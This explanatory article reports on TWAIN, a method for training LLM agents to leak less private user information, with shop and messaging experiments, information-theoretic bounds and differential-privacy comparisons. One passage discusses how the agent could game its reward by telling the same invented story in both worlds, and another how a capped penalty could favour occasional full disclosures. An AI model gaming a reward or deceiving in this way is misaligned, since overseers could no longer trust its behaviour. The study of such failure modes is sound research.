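An agent could win the game by refusing to speak, so He and colleagues built a simulated shop where a silent agent can't find a suitable product. Searches never return one, and the shop's assistant recommends one only after the agent has named at least half of the user's requirements. The assistant also asks about the customer's health, family, work and money. The table shows the results on 128 test tasks adapted from Roh and colleagues, with advantages as percentages. The second observer, gpt-oss-120b, is a larger model from a different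 developer.

| Method | Task success | Advantage of Qwen3-32B | Advantage of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.6 | 80.9 | 53.9 |
| Privacy instructions | 62.3 | 78.9 | 54.7 |
| Agent's model first removes irrelevant details | 35.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Training on the task alone | 87.7 | 91.0 | 57.0 |
| Training that penalises leaks in searches | 91.2 | 86.3 | 60.0 |
| TWAIN | 83.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

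TWAIN cut the main observer's advantage from 80.9 to 3.1 points and raised task success from 58.6 to 83.8 per cent. The gain in success came from practising the task, since training on the task alone raised it to 87.7 per cent. The privacy penalty therefore lowered success by about 4 points.

Penalising leaks in searches failed because the searches contained almost no private information. Even for the untrained agent, the observer's advantage was 2.0 points from the searches and 3.3 from the products viewed and the basket. Nearly all the leak was in the messages to the assistant. Shahriar and colleagues found large leaks through clicks because their websites labelled each option with a possible secret.

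Rewarding the agent for satisfying a disclosure judge looked inadequate after 60 steps, with an advantage of 50.8 points. After 120 steps, the advantage had fallen to 2.3 points, with 95.1 per cent task success. TWAIN had an advantage of 6.2 points and a success rate of 88.3 per cent after 120 steps. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance, but these results don't show that a judge is useless as a training signal.

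The agent could also have earned the full reward by telling the shop the same invented story in both worlds. An audit by another language model found no invented circumstances, and in 98.4 per cent of episodes the messages were only about shopping needs. He and colleagues also trained an observer on each agent's own logs. The observer's advantage was 86.3 points against the untrained agent and 0.2 points against the TWAIN agent.

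The results were weaker when the agent had to write a message based on records that contained private information. TWAIN reduced the observer's advantage from 59.1 to 19.4 points, which still let the observer guess correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Helpfulness fell from 2.75 to 2.60 out of 3. The message was often about the private information, so that information was harder to leave out.

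### What the task itself must reveal

Some disclosure is the price of getting the task done. Let S be the private fact, C what the task needs and V the observer's view. The mutual information I(S; V) measures in bits how much the view reveals about the private fact on average. If an observer can always read C off the view, as a shop can read an order, then

I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C).

The first term on the right is a lower bound for every agent that completes the task. The second is avoidable, because it measures what the view reveals to someone who already knows what the task required.

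Suppose that half of a pharmacy's customers have diabetes, and that 80 per cent of them want glucose test strips, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A pharmacist who sees an order for strips will be 80 per cent sure that the customer has diabetes, however discreet the agent is. The unavoidable leak is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. The avoidable leak is zero if the agent behaves identically for two customers who both want strips, one with diabetes and one buying them for a relative.

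Twins share the same c, so comparing them measures only the avoidable part. A comparison with a randomly chosen user would also penalise the agent for placing the right order. In the messaging test, training against a random alternative left an advantage of 33.2 points, while training against twins left 19.4. The choice of comparison made no such difference in the shop, where the private facts had nothing to do with the products and so the floor was close to zero.

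The trained shopping agent shared fewer irrelevant private details with the shop (0.4 per cent, down from 10.2), but also fewer of the user's requirements (51.8 per cent, down from 64.3).

All this depends on separating c from s correctly. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions, uses a program to certify that the two worlds in each pair have the same public context, the same cost for every permitted action and the same result for every permitted check, so the task gives the model no reason to act differently.

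No one can certify that an agent acts the same whatever the private fact if the agent needs that fact to do its task. An agent negotiating for a client with an upper limit of £100 has to reject a final price of £120, while one whose client has a limit of £150 may accept it. The seller learns something about the limit either way. An agent trained to act the same in both cases would either exceed the first client's limit or miss a deal the second client might have wanted.

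### Repeated sessions

An observer who deals with the same user several times can add up the log-likelihood ratios. Against the untrained shopping agent, the observer's advantage rose from 82.9 points after one session to 93.0 after four. Against the TWAIN agent, it rose from 4.5 points after one session to 9.4 after eight.

He and colleagues prove that over n independent sessions the advantage is at most √(2n · h²), where h² is another measure of the distance between the two distributions of views. They compare their result with growth of 4.5 × √n, which would give 12.7 points after eight sessions. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the advantage will stay below 12.7 points, because the bound grows with √n from a one-session value that can be far above 4.5 points.

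Ghazi and Issa show that if we know only that total variation is at most t per session, the limit after n sessions is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. With t = 4.5 per cent, the limit is 31 per cent after eight sessions and 90 per cent after 50. An agent reaches this limit if it fully reveals the private fact in 4.5 per cent of sessions and reveals nothing in the others. The slower growth in the experiment suggests that the trained agent does not leak this way, but the experiment tested only one observer over eight sessions.

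### A 3 per cent chance of telling everything

A limit of t on total variation is a differential privacy guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = t, so the only difference it allows between the two worlds is the additive δ. If t is 3.1 per cent, an agent can meet the limit by behaving identically in both worlds in 96.9 per cent of sessions and telling the shop everything in the rest. Over a million sessions, that would be 31,000 complete disclosures. The mechanism that publishes a few people's full records has the same problem.

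A mechanism with δ = 0 and ε = 0.062 also allows an advantage of up to 3.1 points, but it protects every user in every session. An observer who starts out 50 per cent sure can never become more than 51.6 per cent sure.

TWAIN does not prove even the weaker guarantee. Its measured advantage of 3.1 points is an average over 128 generated pairs, and an observer would get the same average by always identifying the right world for four of those pairs and guessing at random for the other 124. An observer who is always right about half the pairs and always wrong about the rest would also have a measured advantage of zero, even though the views differ completely in every pair. He and colleagues acknowledge that any measured advantage is a lower bound on the total variation, so a better observer might have a larger advantage.

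The theorem about J covers every observer, but it requires the exact log-likelihood ratio, and training uses a language model's capped estimate. With the exact ratio, a view that is possible in only one of the two worlds would carry an infinite penalty, which no success rate could make up for. With the cap, the penalty for any one session is at most 1.5, so an agent that reveals everything in 3 per cent of sessions loses at most 0.045 on average. Training would favour those disclosures if they raised task success by more than 4.5 percentage points.

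The observers in these tests were also fairly passive, because the shop's assistant asked only one scripted question. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, found that someone who makes a series of ordinary requests, choosing each based on earlier answers, can infer much of what a personalised agent remembers about its user. As a natural next step, He and colleagues suggest testing observers who ask follow-up questions.

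Twins are more demanding than neighbouring datasets in one respect, because they differ in the user's whole private background at once, and protection for neighbours weakens as more records change together. The measurement also avoids two problems with the bound of 2ΔL/T that Yang and Zhu derived for an agent's messages, which grows with message length and requires a value of Δ that nobody has measured. If messages have the same distribution in both worlds, the total variation is zero however long they are.

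A developer who needs a worst-case guarantee can keep s from the agent. If the agent receives only a form with the product, size and budget, and the user would fill it in the same way whatever their private circumstances, the view has the same distribution in both worlds and t is exactly zero. A summary written by a language model does not give this guarantee, because the model reads the private facts and they may affect what it writes. In the simulated shop, such summaries also left out a sixth of the requirements that the untrained agent would have passed on, and task success fell to 35.2 per cent.
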